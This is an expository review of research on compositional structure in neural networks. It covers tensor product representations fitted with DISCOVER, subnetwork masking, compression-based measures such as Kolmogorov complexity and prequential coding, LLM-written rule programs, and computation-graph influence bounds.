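Two-way roles worked for every combination of architecture and task. Average accuracy was above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve cases and 0.973 in the other, bottleneck Transformers that reversed lists. The simpler schemes mostly failed where one would expect. Left-to-right roles generally did better for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing, while neither was usually enough for interleaving. A bag of words, which ignores order, always did badly on these tasks, but it was at least a reasonable approximation when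 the task was to sort letters alphabetically, where input order doesn't matter.

One might suspect that an equation with enough free parameters would fit anything. The neighbour scheme is useful evidence against this, since it has 729 roles but did worse than the two-way scheme with 21 at copying, reversing and interleaving alike. (It can't tell A A B A A A from A A A B A A, but such lists are too rare to explain most of its failures.)

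### Sentences in language models

Large language models produce a vector at every layer for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), rather than one vector for a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for the full stop might summarize the preceding sentence, because the full stop is the first token at which the whole sentence is available. They tested this in seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b, by training a separate network to reconstruct the text from that vector. Reconstruction was perfect for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Word-for-word accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for sentences with more varied grammar.

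DISCOVER then replaced the vectors that this network received. With subject, verb and object as roles, accuracy on the simple sentences stayed perfect. For lists, two-way positions did about as well as the original vectors. For the more varied sentences, positions worked much better than grammatical roles, even when the network had to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The full stop therefore seems to store mainly word order.

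The replacement vectors often did better than the originals. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reconstruction accuracy was 0.71 with the model's own vectors and 0.96 with DISCOVER's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model has an imperfect TPR and that the equation gives a cleaner version of it. This is plausible, since the reconstructing network learned only from the model's own vectors and must have picked up the structure there. But the equation computes its vectors from the words of the sentence, so it can also restore information that the model had partly lost. A score above the original therefore shows that the equation and the model differ, and the replacement's accuracy doesn't measure how much structure the model itself contains.

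These results also don't show whether a language model uses the structure, because a newly trained network, rather than the language model, read it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS itself, using six tasks.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Evaluate expressions such as 7 + −6 * 3 |
| Syllogisms | Pick the first of four conclusions that follows from two premises |
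| Code execution | Predict the output of a short Python function applied to a list |
| Passivization | Turn an active sentence into a passive one |
| Tense | Put a past-tense sentence into the present |
| Questions | Turn a statement into a yes/no question |

The model was right on 76% of syllogisms, 94% of passivization examples and over 96% of examples in the other tasks. DISCOVER replaced the model's vectors in all 25 layers for every token in the part of the prompt that varied between examples, and the model then generated its answer as usual. In the most successful scheme, each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones. A role combines the position of the encoded word with the position of the token whose vector contains it. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as held by the verb".

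With these roles, average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse, so the vectors apparently combine several pieces of information. For the three grammatical tasks, plain two-way positions did almost as well as the best scheme.

The equation gives each number in an arithmetic problem its own term that doesn't depend on the other numbers. If the model's original vectors already contained an intermediate result such as −6 × 3, the replacement would not reproduce it. The model must therefore be able to work out most of these answers from the separate numbers while it generates its output, though DISCOVER doesn't show how.

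### Editing one part at a time

If a representation is a sum of terms, it should be possible to change one part by subtracting its term and adding another:

E(Q, M, Z) − TPR(Z in third place) + TPR(U in third place) ≈ E(Q, M, U)

This edit changes every number in the vector slightly, so it doesn't require any single unit to stand for Z. McCoy and colleagues found that, in the networks trained with letters, the edited vector almost always produced the output for the new list.

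Edits in GPT-OSS succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, across 31 types of edit with 100 examples of each. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits succeeded 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved a word to a new role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model could be made to respond as if the economists were polite. In the tense task, moving a modifier from object to subject succeeded 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases.

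These edits changed the vectors of all the later tokens that were supposed to hold the word. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the word's own vector, replacing one filler with another still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. So a word's identity seems to be stored mostly in its own vector, while its position in the structure seems to be spread over many tokens.

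Two-way positions had fitted the grammatical tasks so well that these edits might have been changing only a word's place in the sequence. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that made the same change in word order but different changes in grammar. For example, moving "popular" from the tutor to the librarian takes it from fifth to eighth place in both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In the first sentence, the word moves from a phrase that modifies the subject to the object. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase that modifies the object. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence would work on the other.

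Edits succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on the sentences they were made for. In pairs with prepositional phrases, they succeeded at most 7% of the time on the other sentence, which is strong evidence that grammar matters. The results were less clear for relative clauses, where one mismatched edit succeeded 61% of the time. Word order probably still plays some part there.

### Pairs that the equation has never seen

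A good fit doesn't show that a network binds fillers to roles in a regular way. With large enough filler and role vectors, W can give every pair its own arbitrary vector, which is the unsystematic solution that Smolensky's proposal was meant to avoid. McCoy and colleagues confirmed the problem by building an encoder that assigned a random vector to each pair. DISCOVER approximated this encoder very well, even though the encoder had no systematic binding.

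They solved this by withholding some pairs while fitting the equation. For example, the lists used for fitting might include the letter A in most positions but never in first place, and the equation would then have to predict the vector for a list that starts with A. This time DISCOVER failed completely on the encoder with random vectors and did well on one built as a true TPR.

The baseline for these results is demanding. It is a guesser who knows which letters remain and which places in the list are free, but not which letter goes where. With n unseen pairs in a list, the guesser is right once in n! attempts, which is half the time for two pairs and one time in six for three. With larger numbers of unseen pairs, DISCOVER scored well above this baseline for every kind of letter network except the Transformers trained to interleave. It also scored well above the baseline for the full stops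 in the middle layers of all seven language models, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

These results depended on a penalty that discourages unnecessary dimensions in the filler and role vectors. The table shows accuracy on GPT-OSS with two unseen pairs, for the examples McCoy and colleagues used to choose the penalty's strength. The baseline is 0.50.

| Task | Without the penalty | With the best penalty |
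|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Syllogisms | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Code execution | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Passivization | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tense | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For vectors from full stops, the penalty raised accuracy with five unseen pairs from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90 in the three language models on which McCoy and colleagues compared penalties. A penalty can't create regularities that the network's vectors lack, so the result still holds. But a failure to generalise may reflect the fitting method rather than the network. In arithmetic, the model may store each number separately for each position, or the equation may have too few digits to learn from.

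McCoy and colleagues withheld these pairs from the equation but not from the network's training. The test therefore examines vectors for inputs that the network could already handle, and a network could pass it and still fail on combinations that are new to it.

Of these experiments, the unseen pairs and the edits provide the best evidence for TPRs, but they don't establish which TPR a network uses. Two-way roles include all the information in left-to-right roles, so an equation with two-way roles can fit a network that only counts from the left. Several other proposals for encoding structure in vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, are also special cases of the fitted equation, and DISCOVER can't distinguish them. The researchers supply the role scheme, although Soulos and colleagues built a version in 2020 that learns its own roles. Most networks have no component that multiplies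 fillers by roles, and it is still unknown how they produce vectors with this structure. All the tasks were regular enough for a short conventional program to solve, whereas ordinary language has many partial regularities.

### Subnetworks for subroutines

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for structure in how a network computes, rather than in what it represents, as DISCOVER does. They call a network structurally compositional to the extent that it breaks a task into subroutines and carries out each one in a separate subset of its weights.

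In one task, the network receives four images, each containing two shapes, and has to find the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it, while the fourth image breaks this rule. A network could achieve high accuracy either by detecting "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the answers, or by learning a single template for images that have both properties, so accuracy alone doesn't show which solution it uses.

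Lepori and colleagues first trained a network on the task and froze its weights. They then searched for a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero, that would leave a subnetwork able to detect "inside" while ignoring "touching". A penalty kept the subnetwork small. They tested the subnetwork on two sets of examples, one where the odd image broke only the "inside" rule and one where it broke only the "touching" rule. Finally, they reversed the mask, which removed the subnetwork and left everything else, and repeated both tests.

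| | Odd image breaks only "inside" | Odd image breaks only "touching" |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork for "inside", if the network is modular | high accuracy | low accuracy |
| The rest of the network, if it is modular | low accuracy | high accuracy |
| Either one, if the network uses a single template | no difference | no difference |

The removal test matters because choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so the search could assemble a detector for "inside" from weights that the original network never used for that purpose. If removing those weights leaves the network unable to detect "inside" but still able to detect "touching", the network probably did use them to detect "inside".

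Lepori and colleagues tested networks on three image tasks, each pairing two of the concepts "inside", "touching" and number of shapes, and on several language tasks about grammatical agreement. In a typical language example, the model had to find the one sentence out of four whose subject and verb didn't agree, such as "the picture by the ministers interest people". They used two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, for images and a small version of BERT for language. They excluded a vision Transformer because it never learned the image tasks well enough.

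The differences in accuracy were generally in the direction expected of modular networks, but some networks were modular for only one of their subroutines. In ResNet50 models trained on number and touching, a small subnetwork handled touching, while the weights for number seemed to be spread more widely. As a control, Lepori and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights. For three of the subroutines, including number in this task, the results from trained networks were not significantly different from those of the random ones.

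Starting from a pretrained BERT made the language subnetworks more reliably modular than training from scratch. The image tasks showed no such benefit.

This definition of compositionality has strict requirements for modularity but weak ones for composition. Every rule in the study joins two yes-or-no conditions with "and", which doesn't require binding or any particular order. A network could have completely separate detectors for "inside" and "touching" without being able to represent which shape is inside which. The researchers also have to name the subroutines in advance, as users of DISCOVER have to name the roles.

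It is also unclear whether networks reuse such subnetworks. In 2021, Csordás and colleagues found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a network that had learned both. But on SCAN, the collection of written commands, subnetworks that solved one portion of the data often failed on others. They concluded that networks don't combine their subroutines flexibly. Lepori and colleagues reply that Csordás and colleagues didn't look for specific operations such as "repeat", though Lepori and colleagues' own experiments don't test whether a subnetwork from one task works in another.

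McCoy and colleagues cite later studies that address the binding problem more directly. These studies examine how language models keep track of which entity has which property, and how Transformers learn to connect a variable in a program with its value. These mechanisms might help explain how a network builds and reads a TPR, which neither DISCOVER nor the search for subnetworks can show alone.

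## Compositionality as compression

DISCOVER and the search for subnetworks both require researchers to name the parts in advance. Elmoznino and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't, at least in theory. They call a representation compositional if it can express many different things and still has a short description as a function of discrete parts. The parts are whatever symbols make the description shortest.

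### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them. Two million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about two million bits, since no program that prints the results is much shorter than a list of them. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. It is low if y contains most of the information in x.

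Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a translator between two languages has the same length whatever x is. The constant matters little for large objects, but codes A, B and C are so small that it would outweigh the differences between them, so they can't be scored this way. No program can calculate K(x) for every x, but any compression method gives an upper limit.

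Larger versions of the codes show that structure reduces complexity. With eight colours, eight shapes and 64 messages, picking out one of the roughly 10⁸⁹ codes that distinguish all the objects takes about 296 bits, while picking out one of the 3.3 billion codes that use one symbol per attribute takes only about 32. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) makes the same comparison in general terms. Specifying an arbitrary code requires listing a message for every object, while specifying a compositional one requires listing a symbol only for each value of each attribute. A large version of Code B, whose second symbol gives colour plus shape, needs only a slightly longer rule than Code A, so a compression measure detects its structure even though topographic similarity doesn't.

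Code C has the shortest description but expresses nothing, so simplicity alone doesn't make a code compositional. Neither does expressiveness, since arbitrary codes have it too. The linguist Simon Kirby and others have argued since the late 1990s that compositional languages emerge from competing pressures to be simple and expressive. The compression definition measures this trade-off as a ratio.

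### The ratio and its terms

Let Z be a table in which each row is the vector a network produces for one input. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program that outputs a compositional Z has four components.

| Component | Cost in bits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Language, p_w | K(p_w) | Gives the probability of each possible sentence |
| Sentences, W | K(W\|p_w) | Describe each vector as a sequence of symbols |
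| Meaning function, f | K(f) | Turns each sentence into a predicted vector |
| Corrections | K(Z\|W, f) | Fix the errors in the predictions |

For a network that processes pictures, a sentence might list the objects in a scene and the relations between them, so the sentences needn't belong to any human language. A sentence with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so common sentences take fewer bits than rare ones. A sentence with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Corrections are usually necessary because sentences are discrete and vectors vary almost continuously, and larger errors take more bits to correct.

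The program uses the language, sentences and meaning function that minimise the total:

K(Z) = min [ K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f) ]

The compositionality of the representation is the total divided by the part that remains once the sentences are known:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

Here K(Z|W) is the number of bits needed to describe the meaning function and the corrections. The numerator is large if the representation distinguishes many things, and the denominator is small if a simple function can rebuild the vectors accurately from their sentences. The lowest possible score is 1, because the numerator includes everything in the denominator.

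Tree reconstruction error needs an evaluator to supply the derivations and restrict the composition function. In the compression-based definition, minimising description length is supposed to do both. The definition allows a lookup table as a meaning function, but every entry adds to the function's length, so it penalises the tables that make other definitions trivial.

In a variant for a fixed language, the sentences W^L are given, for instance because they are messages from artificial agents:

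C^L(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W^L)

This is much easier to estimate because only the meaning function has to be found, but it drops the claim that compression finds the parts.

### A worked example

Suppose a language has 10 words and every sentence is four words long, which gives 10,000 possible sentences. An arbitrary mapping from sentences to vectors needs a table with 10,000 entries. If each word always contributes the same piece of the vector, and the mapping joins the four pieces end to end, 10 entries are enough. A mapping that assigns a piece to each pair of words needs 100 entries.

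To calculate scores with the fixed-language variant, let each vector consist of eight numbers of 8 bits each, and let the data contain the vectors for all 10,000 sentences in random order. Each sentence takes 4 × log₂ 10, or about 13.3 bits, which makes 132,877 bits in total. (A program could save a little by using the fact that no sentence repeats. We also ignore the short description of the language.)

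In the word-by-word mapping, the table has 10 pieces of two numbers each, which take 160 bits. The score is (132,877 + 160) / 160, or about 831. In the arbitrary mapping, knowing the sentences doesn't help, because a program must list all the vectors either way, which takes 640,000 bits. The score is 640,000 / 640,000 = 1. If every sentence has the same vector, there is so little to express that a program needs only 64 bits with or without the sentences, so the score is again 1.

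The last two columns of the table add 8 bits of corrections per vector. In the final column, every sentence also occurs 100 times.

| Mapping | Size of table in bits | No errors | With errors | With errors and 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 160 | 831 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Pair by pair | 3,200 | 42.5 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Arbitrary | 640,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.54 |
| Constant | 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

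Errors nearly eliminate the difference in score between the word-by-word and pair-by-pair mappings, and more data nearly eliminates the difference between these and the arbitrary mapping. This happens because the table has a fixed size, while the number of bits needed for sentences and corrections grows with the data. The formula that Elmoznino and colleagues use for codes built from tables has the same property. Scores are therefore comparable only between samples of the same size with similar amounts of noise. An arbitrary code scores 1 only if the data contain few repetitions.

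### Prequential coding

When the meaning function is a neural network, nobody knows its shortest description. Listing the weights would usually greatly overestimate the length of that description, because networks with millions of weights can compute fairly simple functions. Prequential coding estimates this length from how quickly the network learns. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the principle to Dawid in 1984 and its refinement to Rissanen's work on description length.

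A sender and a receiver both start with the sentences and identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first vector, using the network's prediction to shorten the message. Both then train their networks on that vector, and the sender uses the improved prediction to shorten the next message. If the network gave the correct vector a probability p, the message takes −log₂ p bits. By the end, the receiver has all the data and can reproduce the trained network, so the total number of bits covers both the data and the network.

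Suppose the sender transmits five objects chosen from 64 possibilities, each of which would take 6 bits without any help. With a regular language, the objects might take 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits, or 14 in total, while with an arbitrary one they might still take 6 bits each, or 30 in total. Since K(Z) is 30, the regular language scores about 2.1 and the arbitrary one scores 1. In the regular case, the final network needs 1 bit per object, so 5 of the 14 bits are corrections and the other 9 are an estimate of K(f). *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that, on a graph of bits per object against the amount of data seen, K(f) is the area between the curve and its final level. In practice, researchers add the data in blocks, because retraining after every item would take too long.

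Prequential coding gives only an upper bound on K(Z|W). If a language follows a short rule that the network can't learn, the method will treat the language as arbitrary, so a low score can reflect a weak learner.

### Artificial codes and grammars

Elmoznino and colleagues first tested C(Z) on representations they had built, so they could calculate each term from the program that generated the data. Some representations came from lookup tables like those in the worked example, and others came from small grammars in which each rule joined two vectors and multiplied the result by a matrix specific to that rule. They varied one property at a time and compared C(Z) with topographic similarity.

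| Property increased | C(Z) | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | rises | falls |
| Words in the vocabulary | rises sharply, then falls | falls |
| Numbers in each vector | falls | rises |
| Words that share one table entry | falls | falls |
| Rules in the grammar | falls | varies, with a lot of noise |

C(Z) matched the researchers' expectations in every case. For example, they expected C(Z) to peak at an intermediate vocabulary size, because a language with one word can't express anything, while one with a huge vocabulary and short sentences gets its expressiveness from the number of words rather than from combining them. As expected, the peak moved to larger vocabularies when sentences were longer.

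These results show that the formula behaves as intended, but they give little evidence about whether anyone could measure C(Z) in a real network. Some of the expectations are also debatable. For example, it isn't obvious that a language becomes less compositional when each word contributes a longer vector, if the words still combine in the same way.

The calculations also assume that the program that generated the data is the shortest one that could produce it, which can't always be true. The standard set-up had 1,000 vectors of 64 numbers, with sentences of 16 words from a vocabulary of 10. If each table entry covers a combination of four words, the table has 10,000 entries of 16 numbers, or 160,000 numbers. The data contain only 64,000 numbers, so listing them would be shorter. This affects the exact scores more than the direction of the trend, since a representation that the program can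 only list is not compositional.

### Emergent and natural languages

For languages with real users, Elmoznino and colleagues estimated only the fixed-language variant. They trained agents on a referential game with 64 objects, each with two attributes that could take eight values. Each message had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight. Some agents learned from earlier generations through iterated learning, and others didn't. They then trained a small network to recover the objects from the messages and used prequential coding to estimate K(Z|W^L).

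The languages from iterated learning had much shorter code lengths and so higher scores. The languages produced without iterated learning scored 1, the minimum. Topographic similarity ranked the two groups in the same order, but Elmoznino and colleagues argue that their score has the advantage of a meaningful absolute value, because a score of 1 means that the mapping is entirely arbitrary.

Prequential coding gives an upper limit on complexity, so a score of 1 shows only that this particular network found no useful regularity. The score also depends on how one counts the objects. Elmoznino and colleagues set K(Z) at 64 × 6 = 384 bits, which counts each object once, but their data contained 50 messages for each object. Listing all 3,200 objects in random order would take 19,200 bits. With that numerator, even an arbitrary language could score far above 1, because a learner would only have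 to memorise each message once. The comparison between the two groups doesn't depend on this choice, since both have the same K(Z).

The experiment on natural languages started from 414,010 English image captions. One model translated them into French, Spanish, German and Japanese, and a second model turned each translation into a vector representing its meaning. Elmoznino and colleagues scored only the four translated languages, because the second model had probably trained on much more text in English than in the others.

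The four languages had very similar code lengths, with Japanese slightly shorter than the rest. Elmoznino and colleagues assumed that all four were equally expressive, meaning that K(Z) was the same for each, and concluded that the languages were about equally compositional. Topographic similarity was close to zero for three of the languages and −0.2 for Japanese, which is hard to reconcile with its short code length.

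The results are compatible with natural languages being equally compositional, but they are weak evidence for it. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the languages are equally expressive, which linguists often make but the experiment didn't test. If K(Z) differed between languages, so would the scores. The experiment also kept the embedding model's pretrained word vectors and retrained only the rest of the network, so the estimates mostly reflect how words combine rather than what individual words mean. Because every sentence was a machine translation of an English caption, the languages may also have looked more alike than they are.

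### Whether compression can find the parts

Elmoznino and colleagues didn't estimate C(Z) for any trained network. They outline a possible method that uses an auto-encoder to translate each vector into a sequence of symbols and back. Training would reward both predictable sequences and accurate reconstructions. They warn that the result might be sensitive to the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data. *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, keeps the same definition. But the definition's most distinctive claim, that optimal compression reveals a representation's parts, remains untested on real representations.

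The claim also seems to have a problem in principle. In the worked example, the 10,000 arbitrary vectors scored 1 because the four-word sentences were fixed. If the sentences aren't fixed, a program could treat each number in a vector as a word. Every vector then becomes an eight-word sentence, and the meaning function only has to copy the words. The description still takes about 640,000 bits, but nearly all of them are in the sentences, so K(Z|W) is tiny and C(Z) is enormous. An equally short program could use no sentences and put everything in the corrections, which gives a score of 1. K(Z) is defined only up to a constant, so it doesn't determine which of these programs is the shortest.

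This problem is less serious if the same vectors recur many times, because storing them in a table then takes less space than writing them out each time. But the problem still shows that optimal compression doesn't always determine a unique set of parts.

The parts must also be discrete. A network might represent an object's position and size as two continuous quantities that combine in a simple way. Any finite vocabulary could only approximate these quantities, so the corrections would be long and the score would be low. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that a version for continuous parts may be possible but don't develop one.

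### A definition based on new structure

Three of the four researchers have since proposed a different definition, also based on compression, which measures how much new structure appears when two pieces of data are considered together. The blog post *Defining and quantifying compositional structure* (Elmoznino and Lajoie) introduced it, and *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, October 2026) gave a fuller account.

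Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish structure from noise, which is why coin tosses are so complex. The new definition therefore divides the shortest description of x into a model m_x, which captures the regularities, and a remainder. If several models give equally short descriptions, it uses the simplest. The random vectors that caused trouble for C(Z) would then have a very simple model and a long remainder. If x consists of the pieces x_a and x_b, its new compositional structure is

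C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_xa, m_xb)

This is the length of the shortest program that produces the model of the whole from the models of the pieces.

Computer programs illustrate this, with a library of reusable functions as the model. Suppose two programs each contain the same long block of code once. Turning the block into a function would not shorten either program alone, but it would shorten a program that combines them, so the combined library contains a function that neither separate library has. If the two programs have nothing in common, the combined library is the two libraries side by side, and the score is about zero. The score is also about zero if the second program only uses functions that the first already has.

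Elmoznino and colleagues tested an approximation of this score by evolving strings of 128 symbols. They selected some strings for new structure at five scales, from pieces of four symbols up to the two halves of the string, and others for the total amount of structure. In ten runs of each kind, the first group developed more deeply nested patterns, even though it had fewer and shorter patterns overall. The score therefore rewards hierarchy rather than just regularity, at least with the compression method they used. They say they don't yet know how stable the scores would be with other methods.

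This definition leaves the choice of parts open again, because the result depends on where the data is divided. The researchers conjecture that the natural division maximises the total new structure, but they haven't established this. The parts are also pieces of the data, such as the halves of a string or the quarters of an image. A picture of a red circle doesn't divide into a red piece and a circular piece, although a model of many such pictures might contain both concepts. The new definition therefore complements C(Z) more than replaces it.

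### Rules written by language models

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, ask language models to write the short description themselves. They object that in ordinary tests on new combinations, a correct answer doesn't show what rule the model used, and the supposedly new combinations may have appeared in the model's enormous training data.

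In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each position in the string has two possible letters, and each letter fixes four of the 16 cells. The model sees all 16 strings with their grids and has to write a Python program that produces them. Xu and colleagues convert the program into a table of mappings from letters to cells, then calculate

L = (letters and cells in all the mappings) + 20 × (grids that the program gets wrong)

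The best table has eight mappings, each from one letter to four cells, so its size is 8 × 5 = 40. A table that simply lists the 16 examples has a size of 16 × 20 = 320. The score rescales L so that the best table gets 100 and the list gets 0:

score = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40)

Scores below 0 count as 0. The results below are averages over 30 puzzles of each kind. The kinds differ in whether a letter controls a row, a 2 × 2 block, a column or four random cells. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

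| Model | Rows | Blocks | Columns | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four kinds of puzzle have a solution of size 40, so the differences between columns reflect how hard the rule is to find. Xu and colleagues suggest that rows are easiest because a row forms an unbroken stretch of text. Even on rows, nearly all the models scored lower when the order of the letters no longer matched the order of the rows.

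The two parts of L distinguish different kinds of failure. GPT-4o's programs for rows had an average table size of 47, close to the ideal, but got 15.7 of the 16 grids wrong. For random cells, o3-mini's programs were almost always correct but had an average table size of 318, which is hardly better than listing the examples. Poor programming skills probably don't explain the low scores, because when Xu and colleagues stated the rules for random cells in words, the four models they tested wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time.

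The measure borrows from the compression definition, since a smaller table gives a tighter upper bound on the complexity of the grids given the strings. But it applies to a program that the model writes, not to the model's internal representations. A model may also be able to follow a pattern that it can't state. Given eight of the examples, Qwen-Max produced the correct grids for new strings in every test with rows, but scored only 46.7 for writing the rules of the same kind of puzzle. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode was right 87% of the time with blocks but scored 1.9 for its rules. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two abilities.

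Converting programs into tables also requires hand-written heuristics, which may not work for unfamiliar program styles or more complicated tasks. The method avoids searching for the shortest program, but its scores depend on how well the heuristics identify short programs that a model writes.

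## Compositionality as the structure of a computation

The compression definition is based on the shortest program that describes a system's representations. Ram and colleagues instead start from the function the system computes, which they describe as a series of steps that merge pieces of the input. To work out (2 + 3) × 4, for example, a calculator merges 2 and 3 into 5, then merges 5 and 4 into 20. On this view, a function's compositional structure is the pattern of these merges.

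### Computation graphs

The definition has four components:

- A token encoder e turns each token and its position into a vector.
- A computation graph D shows which vectors merge with which, and in what order.
- A span processor g merges up to k vectors into one.
- A read-out h turns the final vector or vectors into the output.

For an input X with tokens x₁ to x_L, the function is

f(X) = h( g^D(X) ( e(x₁, 1), …, e(x_L, L) ) )

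where g^D(X) means applying g at every merge in the graph for X. In an example with five tokens, writing eᵢ for the vector of token i, the function is

f(X) = h( g( g(e₁, e₂), g( g(e₃, e₄), e₅ ) ) )

Here g merges tokens 1 and 2, and merges tokens 3 and 4. It adds token 5 to the second pair, then merges the two results. The same function can use a different graph for another input of five tokens, so sentences of equal length can have different grammatical structures.

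Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, connect this definition to familiar tests. For instance, they interpret productivity as whether the function is recursive. Recursion lets a system process longer inputs by applying g more times, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers.

### The locus of influence

Ram and colleagues measure the complexity of a function by how strongly each token can affect the output. Suppose that changing one input of g by some amount changes its output by at most c times that amount. A change to a token can then grow by a factor of c at every merge. The absolute locus of influence of token i adds up this growth over all paths from the token to the end of the graph, and the relative locus of influence is the token's share of the total:

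δᵢ = Σ c^(length of path), βᵢ = δᵢ / (δ₁ + … + δ_L)

In the five-token example, each token has only one path. The table gives the results for c = 2.

| Token | Merges on its path | Absolute influence | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2/7 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 2/7 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1/7 |

For general c, the first token has relative influence 1/(2c + 3) and the third has c/(2c + 3). These are the most influence each token could have, so a function might still ignore token 3 entirely.

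The largest values, written δ and β without a subscript, define a function's complexity. If δ is small, replacing one token changes little of the computation, so more of what a learner picks up from one example should carry over to others.

### How architectures compare

Recurrent networks merge tokens from left to right, so the first token passes through nearly every merge. A balanced tree merges neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs. In a Transformer with M layers, every token feeds into every position at each layer. The table applies Ram and colleagues' formulas to eight tokens, with c = 2 and two layers for the Transformers.

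| Architecture | Formula for δ | δ for eight tokens | β for eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, left to right | c^(L−1) | 128 | 0.34 |
| Balanced tree | c^(log₂ L) | 8 | 0.13 |
| Transformer | (Lc)^(M+1) | 4,096 | 0.13 |
| Transformer that attends to K = 2 tokens at a time | L × K^M × c^(M+1) | 256 | up to 0.50 |

Convolutional networks that pool neighbouring results behave much like the balanced tree. The ranking depends on length: the Transformer ranks worst here, but with 40 tokens its δ is 512,000, compared with about 550 billion for the recurrent network. The comparison also assumes the same c throughout, although a Transformer layer and a recurrent step are very different functions.

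The architectures also differ in whether the graph can depend on the input. An ordinary Transformer gives every token some attention, so its graph is the same for all inputs of a given length. The graph can change from one input to the next in networks that follow a parse tree, attend to a few selected tokens, or keep only the largest value in each window.

Ram and colleagues prove that there is always a function with an input-dependent graph that a fixed graph of the same complexity approximates badly on some input. The worst-case error is at least a constant times δ and at most another constant times δ/β. The proof needs several structural assumptions, including that some input comes close to the maximum influence. It is unclear how much the result limits real Transformers, because their attention to most tokens can be so close to zero that the graph effectively varies with the input.

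### A guarantee for new combinations

Another theorem concerns systematicity. Suppose that every part of a test input appeared somewhere in training, though not in that combination, and that each token has a single path through the graph. Then, with high probability,

|test error − training error| ≤ C_N γδ + (2N C_N γδ + 1) √(2 log(2/ξ) / N)

where N is the number of training examples, γ is the sensitivity of the read-out, and ξ is a small chance of failure. A larger δ makes the bound weaker, which is how the theorem connects the structure of a computation to generalisation. The training set may need only about as many examples as there are parts. With eight colours and eight shapes, that would be around 16 rather than 64.

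The bound shrinks with more data only if C_N falls faster than 1/√N, because the second term multiplies C_N by roughly √N. Ram and colleagues point out that a rate of 1/N would give a good bound, but they don't show that C_N falls that fast. In their proof, C_N reflects the distance from a test combination to the nearest training example, which usually shrinks very slowly when vectors have many dimensions. The theorem also assumes that the learner already has the correct token encoder and graph. The graph specifies which parts to merge, so the learner only has to learn how to merge them.

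### The trivial graph

Every function fits the definition, because a graph can feed all the tokens directly into one step. Ram and colleagues acknowledge this but reject such a graph as uninformative. The definition can therefore distinguish between functions only through the complexity measure.

However, absolute influence doesn't penalise the trivial graph. If we treat all four merges in the five-token example as one step, a change to token 3 can still grow by a factor of at most 8, so this step has c = 8. Every path now has length 1, and δ is still 8. By the same argument, collapsing any fixed graph into a single step never increases δ. In the example, relative influence also becomes more equal, with β falling from 2/7 to 1/5.

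The number of vectors that g merges at once does change, from two to five. Limiting this number would exclude the trivial graph for long inputs, but it would also exclude ordinary Transformers, whose steps each take in the whole input. Without such a limit, δ and β describe one way of breaking a function into steps, and the same function can have several.

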